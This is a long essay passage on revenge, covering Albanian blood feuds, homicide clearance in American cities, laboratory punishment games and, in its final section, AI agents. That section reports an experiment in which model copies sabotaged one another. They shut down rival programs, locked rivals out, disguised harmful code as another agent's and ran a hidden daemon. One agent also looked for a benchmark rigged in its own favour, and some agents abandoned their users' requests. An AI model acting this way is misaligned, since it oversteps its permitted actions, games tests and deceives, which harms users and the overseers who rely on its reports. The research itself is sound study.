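When communism ended, the state had to turn collective land back into private property, and many families could not prove which plot was theirs. People from the mountains, now free to move, settled around Shkodër and other towns, often on land others claimed. Mila thinks nearly all new feuds after communism started over land or other property. In the Shala Valley, quarrels about boundaries and water also revived dormant feuds.

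Many Albanians had invested their savings in pyramid schemes that collapsed in 1997. Rioters brought down the government, looters took hundreds of thousands of weapons from state stores, and about 2,000 people died. Mustafa and Young cite a 1998 development report that classified 73% of the murders and violent deaths in 1997 as revenge killings. That figure seems doubtful, because so many motives would have been hard to establish while the state was falling apart. The police attributed only 45 killings to feuds in 1998.

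### What survives of the old rules

Modern feuds often ignore the Kanun's limits on whom an avenger may kill. In 2012, for example, avengers shot and killed a teenage girl and her grandfather near Shkodër. Two years earlier, avengers had killed a pastor in the city because his uncle had killed a man. The pastor's widow, Elona Prroj, described the case to British officials for the Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2024). After the uncle's crime, 25 men of the family shut themselves indoors. Prroj said that avengers usually pass over the killer and choose the youngest and best man of his family, because that death hurts most. Her father-in-law deliberately walked past the other family's house, and nobody touched him because he was old. After her husband's death, once she and his relatives had forgiven the killing, the other 24 men could go out again.

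Whole lineages were already at risk in the early twentieth century, so killing a murderer's relatives is not new. The involvement of gangs is a bigger change. The Home Office note describes two gangs in Shkodër, one of which killed a member of the other. The second gang could not find the men it wanted, so it killed the father and uncle of one of them. That man now regards the deaths as a blood feud and is expected to go after the families of the second gang's leaders, even if the gangs make peace.

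Some mediators now charge large sums for work that custom required them to do without profit. *The "orders" of the Canon of Lek Dukagjin are still applied* describes a man who has stayed indoors for more than twenty years because of a shot his brother fired on New Year's Day 2001. He told Vocaj that one elder had wanted €10,000 just to begin mediating.

Confinement is the custom that has lasted best. The BBC's *The children trapped by Albania's blood feuds* follows teachers who travel by road and boat to reach Niko, a 13-year-old whose life is in danger because of events that happened before he was born.

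### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of how many families live like this vary enormously.

| Source | Year | Families in a feud | Confined families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious institutions in Shkodër | 2014 | 238 | 138 |
| Prosecutor's Office, Shkodër district | 2014 | 200 | 25 |
| Ombudsman | 2015 | – | 60 |
| Committee of Nationwide Reconciliation | 2016 | – | 398 |
| State Police | 2017 | – | 60 |
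| Liljana Luani's door-to-door survey | 2017 | 591 | 37 |
| State Police | 2021 | – | 75 |

The survey's 591 families are those with a feud, while the 75 that the police reported in 2021 are those too frightened to leave home. Much of the disagreement between the two figures is therefore about definitions, although the Home Office note compares them as if they counted the same thing. Counts of confined families also differ. Luani, a teacher who visits confined children, found only 37, about half the police figure.

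The prosecutors' figure is also low because their officers visited 200 families known to be in conflict over a killing, and only 25 agreed to make a report. Many of the others may have been too proud or too afraid to ask for help. Police figures do not always match each other either. The Shkodër regional office listed 68 confined families in 2016, more than the 60 that headquarters counted nationwide in March 2017, although some of the 68 had moved away.

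Counts of feud killings also differ. In most years, Operazione Colomba, an Italian peace group, found more in press reports than the police counted.

| Year | Police | Operazione Colomba |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 4 | 7 |
| 2014 | 4 | 4 |
| 2015 | 0 | 2 |
| 2016 | 1 | 6 |
| 2018 | 1 | 5 |
| 2019 | 0 | 5 |

The police figures are first impressions, and the courts decide whether a killing belonged to a feud. Since 2013 the minimum sentence for feud murder has been 30 years, so defence lawyers have a strong reason to present a feud killing as ordinary murder. The government told the United Nations in 2019 that courts had convicted 41 people of feud murder since 2012 and acquitted 39. The police had recorded only 16 such killings in those years, so many of the trials must have concerned older killings or several defendants. The General Prosecutor's Office told Vocaj that there had been 32 fatal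 feud crimes in ten years, about twice the police total for 2013 to 2022.

Almost everyone who counts Albania's feuds has an interest in the result. Albania wants to join the European Union, and Dawn reports that officials are reluctant to publicise figures that might hurt the country's reputation. Campaign groups need donors, and some sources accuse them of inflating their numbers. Letters certifying a feud have helped Albanians claim asylum abroad. Britain's Upper Tribunal found the Committee of Nationwide Reconciliation, which produced the highest count of confined families, "wholly unreliable" as a source of such letters.

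The most alarming estimate of feud deaths in Albania, at least 9,500 between 1991 and 2008, is almost certainly wrong. It comes from Global Initiative, a research group on organised crime. The police counted 209 feud killings from 1998 to 2008. If their count is even roughly right, reaching 9,500 would require more than 1,300 feud killings a year from 1991 to 1997, or over 40 per 100,000 people. But the collapse of 1997 killed only about 2,000 people.

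### The figures up to 2026

The police count of feud killings fell from 45 in 1998 to 13 in 2002 and 5 in 2005, and was never above 2 between 2015 and 2022. Later figures are harder to find, and INSTAT's official *Crime and Criminal Justice Statistics 2025* (2026) includes feud murders in intentional homicide without a separate number. In July 2026 the interior minister announced that killings had reached a historic low, with 18 in the first half of the year, according to ABC News' *Vrasjet, Shqipëria në minimum historik* and related press reports. Even if all 18 were feud killings and the rate stayed the same, the yearly total would be about 36, below the 45 that police attributed to feuds in 1998.

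The feuds that remain can last decades. BalkanWeb traces one to 1994, when a police officer named Ndue Kaza died after intervening in a conflict involving sons of the Gjini family. His brother Martin shot two Gjini brothers dead in 1997 and hid in Britain, which did not extradite him until 2018. Another Kaza brother was killed in Belgium in 2024, and Pjetër Kaza was shot dead at his door in June 2025. The police suspect a surviving Gjini brother of the last killing.

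In September 2026 someone shot and killed a 65-year-old man in his car in Mirditë, another northern district. Albanian Daily News' *65-Year-Old Man Shot Dead in Northern Albania* (2026) reports that his brother had died the same way in 2023, shortly after leaving prison. The police had not confirmed a motive.

### Missing courts, corrupt courts or a convenient excuse

The simplest explanation is that revenge returned because the state disappeared. Albania's ombudsman, Igli Totozani, said, "Where the state is absent, vendetta replaces it." The timing fits well, since killings rose when the state was weakest and fell as it recovered. The police partly credit the tougher sentences of 2013 for the decline, but most of the decline had happened by 2005. Emigration probably also helped, because many threatened families left the country.

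But state weakness does not explain why feuds were concentrated in the north, because the revolt of 1997 was at least as serious in the south. Elsa Ballauri, a human rights campaigner, told the Belgian researchers that southerners also kill for revenge but nobody there calls it blood feud. Part of the difference may therefore be in what people call the killings. The rest probably comes from northern custom, from which people learned whom to blame and what their neighbours expected of them.

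Basler (2021), in *An Endless Funeral Feast*, also thinks state weakness is an incomplete explanation, because people needed a reason to prefer the Kanun. He finds that reason in their distrust of the courts. Corruption came up in nearly all his interviews, whatever the speaker's politics. If a rich killer can bribe a judge, revenge may look like the only punishment he cannot avoid. A UNICEF official similarly told the Home Office that people in small communities know whether the local police and judges take bribes. Albania removed many judges and prosecutors after vetting them for corruption, but this left fewer people to handle cases and caused long delays.

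Distrust alone cannot explain the return of feuding either, because Albanians complain about corrupt courts even in places where nobody feuds. The Kaza case also fits that explanation poorly. Two of Martin's brothers died after Britain had sent him back to face Albanian justice, so if the police are right about the motive, his return did not satisfy the other family.

Many Albanian experts think that criminals use the Kanun as an excuse. Alfred Koçobashi, of the ombudsman's office, estimated that 80% of so-called feud killings were ordinary crime. This fits the gangs of Shkodër, but not a boy from Lezhë whose father was killed in 2009. Vocaj reports that neighbours taunted the boy for leaving the death unavenged. At 17 he killed the brother of his father's killer and was sentenced to eight years in prison. Marku (2026), in *Jetim që 4 vjeç, u rrit me hakmarrjen në mendje*, reports that he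 benefited from an amnesty in July 2026.

His case suggests that even an honest court may not end a feud if neighbours do not accept a prison sentence as enough for a killing. *On Revenge and Death* (Novik, 2026) finds that a mother, wife or sister often urges a man to take revenge. Prroj's group tries to change this by honouring mothers who forgive.

### Unsolved killings in American cities

Chicago has roughly as many people as Albania, but it had more than 550 homicides in 2024. The United States has plenty of courts, but many killers are never brought before one. Police "clear" a case when they arrest and charge someone, or when they identify a suspect they cannot arrest, for instance because he has died. According to the FBI, American police cleared more than 90% of murders in the early 1960s, about half in 2021 and 2022, and about 61% in 2024.

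The early figures may make the police of the time look more effective than they were, because officers could make arrests on weaker evidence and dealt with more killings within families. But the recent rates are still low, and even lower in some places. The University of Chicago Crime Lab found that Chicago police cleared 26% of homicides in 2016 and only 5% of shootings in which the victim survived. The unsolved nonfatal shootings matter most for revenge because the victims are alive to retaliate themselves.

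Harsher sentences cannot easily make up for such low odds. In the example of the stolen cow, a court that caught 26% of thieves would need a penalty of more than 38 to outweigh a gain of 10. At 5%, it would need a penalty of more than 200.

Police also make arrests less often when a murder victim is Black. In 2018 the Washington Post examined about 50,000 killings over a decade in large American cities. Police had made an arrest in 63% of those with a white victim and 47% of those with a Black victim.

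### The code of the street

The sociologist Elijah Anderson spent years in poor Black neighbourhoods of Philadelphia and described what he saw in *Code of the Street* (1999). Many residents did not expect the police to come when called, or to treat them fairly if they did. A young man protected himself by showing that he would retaliate for any insult or attack. Parents who hated violence still let their children learn to look tough, because a boy who seemed unwilling to fight became a target. Some of these boys were vengeful, while others were only acting, and the act could protect them as long as nobody tested it.

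Drug dealers have an even stronger reason to retaliate. The criminologists Bruce Jacobs and Richard Wright interviewed active offenders in St. Louis for *Street Justice* (2006). A dealer who loses his stock to a robber can hardly report the theft, so he effectively has no recourse to the courts.

Fieldwork like this is good for showing how people reason, but it cannot measure how much of a city's violence the code causes. Anderson also blamed joblessness and racism, which were present on the same streets.

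### Legal cynicism and homicide

Kirk and Papachristos (2011), in *Cultural Mechanisms and the Persistence of Neighborhood Violence*, examined the role in Chicago of legal cynicism, a shared view that the law is illegitimate, unresponsive and unable to keep people safe. They combined a 1994–95 survey of residents with census data and police records of later homicides. Poverty and violence fell across the city in the 1990s, but homicide stayed high in some neighbourhoods, and legal cynicism helped explain which ones.

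Cynicism about the law is different from approval of violence. Among 8,782 people surveyed in 343 Chicago neighbourhoods, Black and Latino residents were less tolerant of violence and other deviant behaviour than white residents. Cynicism was higher in very poor neighbourhoods, regardless of the resident's race. *Race, Legal Cynicism, and the Machine Politics of Drug Law Enforcement* links cynicism in Black neighbourhoods to worries about protection from drug crime, when the city's policy did more to punish than to protect.

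Distrust can also make crimes harder to solve. Kirk and Matsuda (2011) found that crimes in Chicago were less likely to end in an arrest in neighbourhoods where residents were more cynical about the law. If witnesses stay silent because they expect nothing from the police, the police solve fewer cases, which gives later witnesses even less reason to talk.

### Correlation and cause

This circle makes cause and effect hard to separate. Low clearance rates might lead to revenge, but revenge also lowers clearance rates, because a victim who plans to shoot back will not help a detective. A wave of killings also overloads detectives. Poverty, segregation and easy access to guns could produce both distrust and violence. Kirk and Papachristos measured cynicism before the homicides and controlled for neighbourhood conditions, which helps, but the neighbourhoods were already violent before the survey.

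Murder does not always increase when police solve a smaller share of cases. Between 1991 and 2000, the American murder rate fell from 9.8 to 5.5 per 100,000 even though the clearance rate slipped from about 67% to 63%.

A scandal in Milwaukee came closer to a natural experiment. In early 2005 a newspaper revealed that off-duty police officers had badly beaten a Black man named Frank Jude. Matthew Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk estimated in 2016 that residents made about 22,000 fewer emergency calls over the following year, mostly in Black neighbourhoods. Homicides rose by 32% in the six months after the story. But in 2020 Michael Zoorob showed that the estimated drop in calls depended heavily on the method of analysis. The rise in homicides could have had other causes, and nobody showed that the extra killings were acts of revenge.

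Shootings seem to lead to more shootings. Ben Green, Thibaut Horel and Papachristos mapped links between people whom Chicago police had arrested together. They estimated in 2017 that 63% of 11,123 shootings had spread through this network from an earlier one, on average after about four months. Some of that must be retaliation, but friends who take the same risks also tend to get shot. A better test would compare what happens after similar solved and unsolved shootings. This is hard because police records often do not show whether one shooting avenged another.

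### Absent, unreliable or partial

Revenge probably returned to Albania mainly because the state was not enforcing the law. Feud killings were common while the state was collapsing and fell by about 90 percent within eight years of the state's lowest point, even though the courts were still corrupt and the Kanun was as well known as ever. Unreliable courts and local expectations better explain the few feuds that have continued since.

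Unlike in Albania, revenge in American cities did not return after a collapse of the state. Police there enforce the law, but unreliably, especially when the victim of a shooting survives. Residents of poor Black neighbourhoods also have grounds to see the police as biased, since they are less likely to solve killings of Black victims yet arrest many Black residents for lesser offences. The Chicago studies cannot separate complaints about unreliability from complaints about bias, because their survey measure of cynicism covers both. The evidence that distrust contributes to violence is fairly good, but nobody has shown how much of the violence is revenge that a fairer or more effective police force would have prevented.

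Sending more officers can help where the police are absent, but it may make things worse where people see the police as another enemy. The confined man in Shkodër told Vocaj that after his brother fired the fatal shot, the police beat and tortured him, his father and his other brothers for two nights. If his account is true, the police punished relatives for one man's act, as the avengers did.

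## Whether formal enforcement reduces the wish for revenge: experiments and surveys

A court can reduce revenge by deterring people from acting on the wish for it, or by weakening the wish itself. Homicide counts cannot show which has happened, just as they could not show whether Elias's or Durkheim's explanation was right. If the court only deterred people, revenge may return quickly when the court fails, as it did among some Albanian families in the 1990s. Economists have tried to measure the wish more directly with laboratory games and surveys.

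### Punishing the punisher

Much of this research uses the public goods game. In a common version, each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared project. For every token in the project, each player receives 0.4 tokens, even if they contributed nothing. Players can then punish one another, usually by spending one token to take three away from someone else.

In the table, three players contribute everything and the fourth decides whether to join them. If he keeps his tokens, each of the three spends 2 tokens to punish him. He then spends 2 to punish each of them in return, which economists call counter-punishment.

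| What happens | Each of the three | Fourth player |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | 32 | 32 |
| Fourth player keeps his tokens | 24 | 44 |
| The others punish him | 22 | 26 |
| He punishes them back | 16 | 20 |

With punishment, free riding earns 26, less than the 32 from contributing. After the counter-punishment, nobody is better off than if all four had kept their tokens, and the three who contributed are worse off.

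Most early experiments did not let punished players retaliate. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, Nikiforakis (2004) had 60 students at the University of London play ten rounds in which they could punish and retaliate, and ten with no punishment at all. Players could retaliate once, and only against people who had just punished them. Another 24 students could punish but not retaliate. The table gives average contributions out of 20.

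| | No punishment | Punishment only | Punishment and counter-punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 3.5 | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 0.1 | 12.5 | 2.7 |
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.6 | 10.4 | 5.0 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.8 | 9.3 | 3.1 |

(The paper's text gives 3.8 instead of 5.0, but its three session averages come to 5.0.)

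Players retaliated against only 25 to 30% of punishments, but this was enough to make others reluctant to punish. About 30% of free riders contributed more after being punished, compared with 78 to 89% in an earlier experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter that did not allow retaliation. In most rounds, groups earned less than they did without punishment. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis 2008), attributes the retaliation partly to strategy and partly to a desire to return the harm.

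The middle column shows how much an institution could achieve just by preventing acts of revenge. The software gave players no way to retaliate, and cooperation survived. Nothing suggests that these players resented punishment any less. The comparison is rough because only three groups of four played each punishment-only version.

Later experiments support the main result. Engelmann and Nikiforakis ran the game for 30 rounds, in case groups needed time to settle down. Punishment raised earnings when players could not avenge it, but not reliably when they could. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, tested 336 students at the University of York, some playing alone and some in teams of three that discussed each decision in an online chat. Allowing both punishment and counter-punishment raised contributions slightly, but the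 increase was not statistically significant. With only 10 or 12 groups in each version, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

The York chats are a rare record of what people were thinking when they retaliated. Two coders read them independently, and emotion was the only motive that reliably predicted counter-punishment. Players also retaliated about as strongly against someone who had punished a free rider as against someone who had punished a generous contributor.

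Bolle, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Vendettas*, studied something closer to a feud. Two rivals each began with some chance of winning a prize and could attack each other's chances. Purely self-interested players should have avoided a ruinous fight, but 60 to 80% of cases ended in the worst possible outcome, whether or not the rivals had started with equal chances. By 2014 the researchers put the share of cases ending this way at two thirds and had found that cooling-off periods reduced aggression. Players could still attack after a pause, so it probably worked by letting anger fade, though it also gave them time to think about what they could lose. King Alfred's seven-day siege and the 30-day Albanian truce may have helped in the same way.

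### Choosing who punishes

People who dislike these exchanges of punishment might prefer to hand the job to somebody else. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 players choose, before each of 30 rounds, between a group whose members could punish or reward one another and a group without such powers. About a third chose the first group at the start. By the end more than nine in ten did, and they contributed nearly everything they had. The experiment shows that people came to prefer enforcement, but it doesn't show that they preferred a central punisher, because they were still punishing one another.

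In a 2012 experiment, Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski let players either punish free riders on a shared project themselves or pay beforehand into a fund that punished them automatically, much as a town pays a sheriff. The fund cost money even when there was nobody to punish. Most players still chose it, provided that it also punished people who contributed to the project but not to the fund.

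Ernst Fehr and Tony Williams let players move between groups with different rules. Players left groups whose members punished one another without an agreed standard. They moved to groups whose members could first agree on what each person ought to contribute, and then either punished one another or elected a judge to do it. The two arrangements worked about equally well. A shared standard may therefore prevent much of the damage from private punishment even without a central authority, which is consistent with the importance of arbiters and agreed tariffs in Montenegro and among the Enga.

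These choices are weak evidence about feelings, because a player who is furious with a free rider has good reason to vote for a judge. The legal scholar Bilz argues that victims value punishment because it restores the status and self-worth that the crime took from them. On this view, victims usually prefer to let the state punish, but the state can leave them unsatisfied. A court would then reduce the wish for revenge by satisfying it in each case, and would do nothing for the family of a victim whose killer was never caught.

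An online experiment by Michael Stagnaro, Antonio Arechar and David Rand (2017) comes closer to testing whether enforcement changes people. About 500 Americans played a public goods game, some with a central system that punished free riders and some without. They all then played other games without that system. Those who had played under it gave more money to strangers but were no less willing to pay to punish a selfish person. This is some evidence that good enforcement makes people more generous without making them less punitive. However, the players were punishing someone who had wronged a third person, which may not feel like revenge, and they experienced the system for only a few minutes, which is very different from growing up under one.

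### Sixteen groups of students

People from different countries behave differently in the same game. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Many players punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne and common in Athens and Muscat. When punishment was allowed, students contributed an average of 18 of their 20 tokens in Boston and 5.7 in Athens. In five cities, allowing punishment did not significantly raise contributions.

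Revenge seems to explain part of this. Players never learned who had punished them, but generous contributors were the most likely suspects, and players punished them more after being punished themselves in the previous round. This pattern was clear in seven cities and weaker in two more. Preventing direct revenge had shifted some of it onto people who might have done nothing.

Herrmann and colleagues then compared antisocial punishment with a World Bank score for the rule of law, which covers the police, the courts and the likelihood of crime. The score runs from −2.5 to 2.5, and each extra point was associated with a drop of about 0.6 in the tendency to punish antisocially, on a scale where a player could assign up to 10 punishment points. The countries scored from −1.23 to 1.96, so the estimated tendency differed by about 2 punishment points between the countries with the weakest and strongest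 rule of law. The difference in actual punishment was smaller, because the statistical model allows the tendency to fall below zero, but players could not assign fewer than zero points.

The rule of law had almost no connection with how hard students punished free riders, so good courts did not seem to reduce the wish to punish wrongdoers. But students from countries with good courts were less likely to punish people who had done nothing wrong. That difference matters because badly aimed revenge weakens deterrence.

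It is also uncertain whether the courts caused the difference. The comparison covers only 15 countries, because two of the cities were in Switzerland, but the calculation treats each group of four students as a separate piece of evidence. Countries with strong courts also tend to differ from others in wealth and in how readily people trust strangers. Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies*, pooled 83 studies and found that punishment increased cooperation more where trust was higher. Causation could also run the other way, since good courts must be hard to build where people retaliate against anyone who enforces a rule. Some antisocial punishment is unrelated to revenge, since players may want to finish ahead of others or resent people whose generosity makes them look bad.

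### Burglary victims in 53 countries

Mocan (2008), in *Vengeance*, used answers from more than 89,000 people in 53 countries to a crime survey that asked what sentence they would give a man of 20 who had stolen a colour television in his second burglary. He measured vengeful feeling as the difference between the answers of people who had suffered a burglary and those of otherwise similar people who had not. He did not treat a wish for long sentences as vengeance in itself, since people differ in what they think is fair.

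Burglary victims wanted harsher sentences for a burglar. Victims of robbery or bicycle theft did not, which suggests that the burglary victims were not just more worried about crime in general. But assault victims also wanted a burglar punished more harshly, so the wish was not always specific to the crime a person had suffered.

The next table shows by how much burglary raised the share of people who wanted each sentence. The ranges come from two ways of adjusting for differences between countries.

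| Sentence wanted | Stronger rule of law | Weaker rule of law |
|---|---|---|
| Any time in prison | 7% | 6–7% |
| At least two years | 10–12% | 21–27% |
| At least four years | 0% | 21–29% |

These increases are relative. If 20 in 100 people wanted at least two years, a 25% increase would make it 25 in 100. The increases also add the effect of a burglary in the current or previous year to that of an earlier burglary, so they describe someone who has suffered both.

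The contrast in the last row is probably exaggerated, because Mocan enters zero for any estimate that is not statistically significant. In a similar comparison of rich and poor countries, one of the zeros for rich countries replaces an estimated rise of about 10%.

A larger problem is that the survey asked about prison, which is the state's punishment. A victim who wants a burglar jailed for four years may have no wish to harm him personally, and one who plans to beat him up may not care about the sentence. Victims' stronger reaction in countries with weak courts might also reflect a greater loss, since many of these countries are poor and a television there can cost months of income.

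Vengeful feeling by this measure was also stronger in countries that were poor, less educated or recently at war, and 53 countries are too few to separate these influences reliably. After Mocan adjusted for the other national differences, people in countries with a stronger rule of law wanted longer sentences overall, perhaps because they had more faith in the courts. *Vengeance* (Mocan, 2013) extends the study to 66 countries. Its summary links vengeful feelings to low education, low income and interrupted democracy but does not mention the rule of law.

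Violence may also make people less willing to rely on law. *Anger and support for retribution in Mexico's drug war* (García-Ponce, Young and Zeitzoff, 2021) draws on a survey of 1,200 people in western Mexico and argues that anger at violence increases the demand for harsh punishment, even at the expense of the rule of law. If so, weak courts and vengeful feelings could reinforce each other.

### How long the wish lasts

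An individual's wish for revenge seems to fade slowly. In Mocan's data, a burglary before the previous year still made people want harsher sentences, but it had less than half the effect of a more recent one. Because individual anger eventually fades, a habit of revenge that lasts for generations must depend on something else, such as what parents teach or what people expect of their neighbours.

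Several studies suggest that people keep such habits when they move. In research that Mocan cites, Edward Miguel, Sebastian Saiegh and Shanker Satyanath found that footballers in five European leagues received more cautions and ejections for rough play if they came from countries with a history of war or armed conflict. As with Restrepo's hockey players, though, rough play is only a loose measure of vengefulness.

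The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that white settlers from the herding regions of Scotland and Ireland brought a code of honour to the American South. In their view, herders developed this code because their animals were easy to steal and they needed a reputation for fighting back. In experiments at the University of Michigan in the 1990s, an accomplice bumped into students and swore at them. Southern students showed a larger rise in stress hormones than northerners and behaved more aggressively afterwards, although they were living in the North under the same police.

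The economist Pauline Grosjean tested whether institutions affect how long such a code survives. In 2014 she reported that homicide was still higher in southern counties where more Scots and Scots-Irish had settled by 1790. She found no such link in the North, where similar settlers had lived under stronger courts and government. Her study is better evidence than the surveys are that formal enforcement can weaken the wish for revenge, because it compares people of similar origin under different institutions. But the North and South also differed in slavery and much else, and homicide rates cannot show whether northern descendants had less of a wish for revenge or merely less reason to act on it.

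## Retaliation, truces and compensation among AI agents

Researchers can assume that the wish for revenge exists in people, even if they measure it badly, but they cannot assume that it exists in AI agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a large language model, that act over many steps towards a goal. An agent that retaliates may be protecting its task, obeying an instruction or imitating the human writing in its training data. A vindictive agent would retaliate even when it had nothing more to gain, and in many different situations.

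### Three agents and one program

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set up a conflict in which no agent had wronged another (*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 2026). Researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite one Python program, giving each copy a different target language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 of these four-hour episodes for each model they tested.

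All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals by shutting down their programs, locking them out of the shared machine and disguising harmful code as another agent's. The sabotage grew more aggressive as the conflict went on.

Anthropic sorted the endings into three groups: force, when one agent locked the others out; passivity, when all but one gave up; and truce, when every agent agreed to stand down or settle the matter in some other way. Mythos 5 had the highest truce rate, at 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still going after four hours.

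Mythos 5 was less gentle than the 98% figure alone would indicate, because in some episodes one agent locked the others out before letting them back in and making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can resort to force sooner.

Agents that made peace often left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent, which had been running a hidden program against its rivals, admitted, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which programming language gave the fastest program. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result, even though this meant abandoning their users' requests.

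Little of this looks like revenge. The agents kept overwriting one another's work, so each had a practical reason to get rid of the others. Those that reached a truce then helped repair the damage, which a vindictive agent would have no reason to do. But while a conflict lasts, an observer can't tell whether an agent is sabotaging a rival to complete its task or out of anger. A cleaner test would be to let one agent finish its task and then give it a chance to harm a former rival.

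The experiment is better evidence of misplaced blame. The researchers' instructions caused the conflict, but the agents blamed one another, much as the owner of a stolen cow might blame his neighbour for a stranger's theft.

### Apologies and payments

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do after one takes advantage of another. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table shows a player's penalty points in one version of the game, where fewer points are better.

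| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 10 |
| You defect | 0 | 6 |

Defecting always saves a player 2 or 4 points, but two players who both cooperate do better than two who both defect.

The researchers tested four commercial models, each playing against a copy of itself. They told the agents how the previous round had ended instead of letting them play it. Each agent decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and chose its next move. The study produced 8,640 records of these games, which varied in their outcomes, penalties and histories.

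Apologies alone often failed to restore cooperation. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they exploited the other player and nearly always cooperated afterwards, but their victims cooperated only 66% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 46% with Gemini. Mistral Large 3 apologised even when it was the victim. In 30 such games where the agents knew only the last outcome, both agents apologised and then defected.

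In 480 of the games, an agent that apologised could also take over some of the other player's penalty points. If the agent had exploited the other player, it had 0 points and the other player had 10, so taking over 5 would leave each with 5. The next table covers the 30 games per model in which the agent had exploited the other player.

| Model | Games with a payment | Average payment | Both cooperated after the payment |
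|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 |

Payment seemed to help Gemini agents make peace. When they apologised without paying, both players cooperated in only 4 of 22 games. Claude agents showed the opposite pattern. Both players cooperated in 9 of the 16 games without a payment, a much higher share than in the games with one. The agents chose whether to pay, so the games with payments may have differed in other ways, and Ufeoshi and colleagues do not claim that the payments caused anything. The payments also had no lasting effect on anyone's score, because each game ended with the next move.

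In the same games, the agents differed widely in how often they defected just after a partner had exploited them. Mistral did so in 59 of 60 games, Gemini in 39, Claude in 28 and GPT-5.5 in only 2. This is weak evidence of how vindictive they are, because defecting in this game saves points, whereas the owner of the stolen cow lost 6 by taking revenge. An exploited agent may defect to punish its partner or just to avoid another penalty of 10.

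Some agents also seem to have confused the game's two moves, Option A and Option B, which can make a mistake look like revenge. Claude sometimes proposed to "cooperate" by having both players choose A, although A meant defecting. In all 30 games in which Mistral had been the victim and could offer a payment, it recommended A and then chose it.

One exploited Gemini agent made something like a threat: "If you keep choosing OptionA, I will have to switch to OptionA." Both players then cooperated. The warning was about the other player's future choices, so it was closer to deterrence than revenge.

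### Punishing unfairness at a cost

An experiment comes closer to testing vindictiveness if punishers must give something up and gain nothing later from punishing. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used such a game to compare 4,068 agents, built on four models, with more than a thousand people. One player divided 30 points with another, either equally or by keeping up to 20. An observer with 10 points of its own could then give up between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the divider's share. Each round involved new players, so the observer could not gain a reputation by punishing.

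Suppose the divider keeps 16 of 30 points and an observer must give up 9 to punish. An observer who punishes destroys 25 points, 16 of the divider's and 9 of its own, because the divider took one point more than half. People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as they had to give up more points. The models punished more often than people did, and the number of points they had to give up affected their decisions less. They usually accepted an equal split, but their punishment rose sharply at 16 to 14 and hardly changed as the division became more unfair. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four, punished more when it had to give up more points. The number of points had a greater effect on o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that reason at length before answering, but still less than on people.

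These agents were willing to do harm for no gain, which is part of being vindictive. But the divider had not wronged the observer, so the game measures willingness to enforce fairness, not a desire for revenge. It is also unclear what giving up 9 points means to a language model. The human players received money for their points, though only a hundredth of a yuan per point.

The agents punished more when the researchers asked them to rate their feelings before deciding. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that the models act on something like emotion, and argue that it cannot just be a pattern inherited from training data. That doesn't quite follow, because a question about feelings may itself prompt a model to imitate an angry person. The researchers had also given each agent the age, gender and psychological profile of a real participant, including a score for how strongly injustice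 upset them. An agent with a high score may punish because the profile describes someone who would.

### Almost no retaliation in small models

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked more directly for revenge. He had agents play the same public goods game with punishment that Herrmann and colleagues had used with students in 16 cities. The agents used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models small enough to run on a researcher's own computer.

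If agents retaliated, those that received more punishment in one round should have dealt out more in the next. The correlation was close to zero at every size, ranging from −0.13 to +0.12. At three sizes, agents punished generous contributors more than free riders, as students in some cities had. But at two of those sizes, they already did so in the first round, before any agent had a punishment to avenge.

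This result may reflect the game's design more than the models. The instructions told agents that nobody would know who had punished them, so a punished agent could only guess whom to blame. The students also had to guess, and many still retaliated, but they knew how much they had been punished. Teo's printed instructions for the punishment decision show what each player contributed that round but do not mention earlier punishment. Agents that saw only this did not know of any punishment to retaliate for.

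Teo's software also recorded unreadable answers as decisions not to punish. He thinks this lowered total punishment without much affecting the correlation. Even if he is right, larger and newer models might behave differently.

### Why these results do not establish a lasting preference

In some experiments, agents retaliate because their instructions tell them to. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents bid for shares of a resource over ten rounds. The prompt advised each agent to bid low if its opponent did, and to punish exploitation by bidding high in the next round. In their written reasoning, the agents dropped punishment in the final round because it could no longer influence anyone. A vindictive agent would still have wanted to punish. Many people do punish in similar circumstances. In the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues,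 for example, some players destroyed their own money after a grab.

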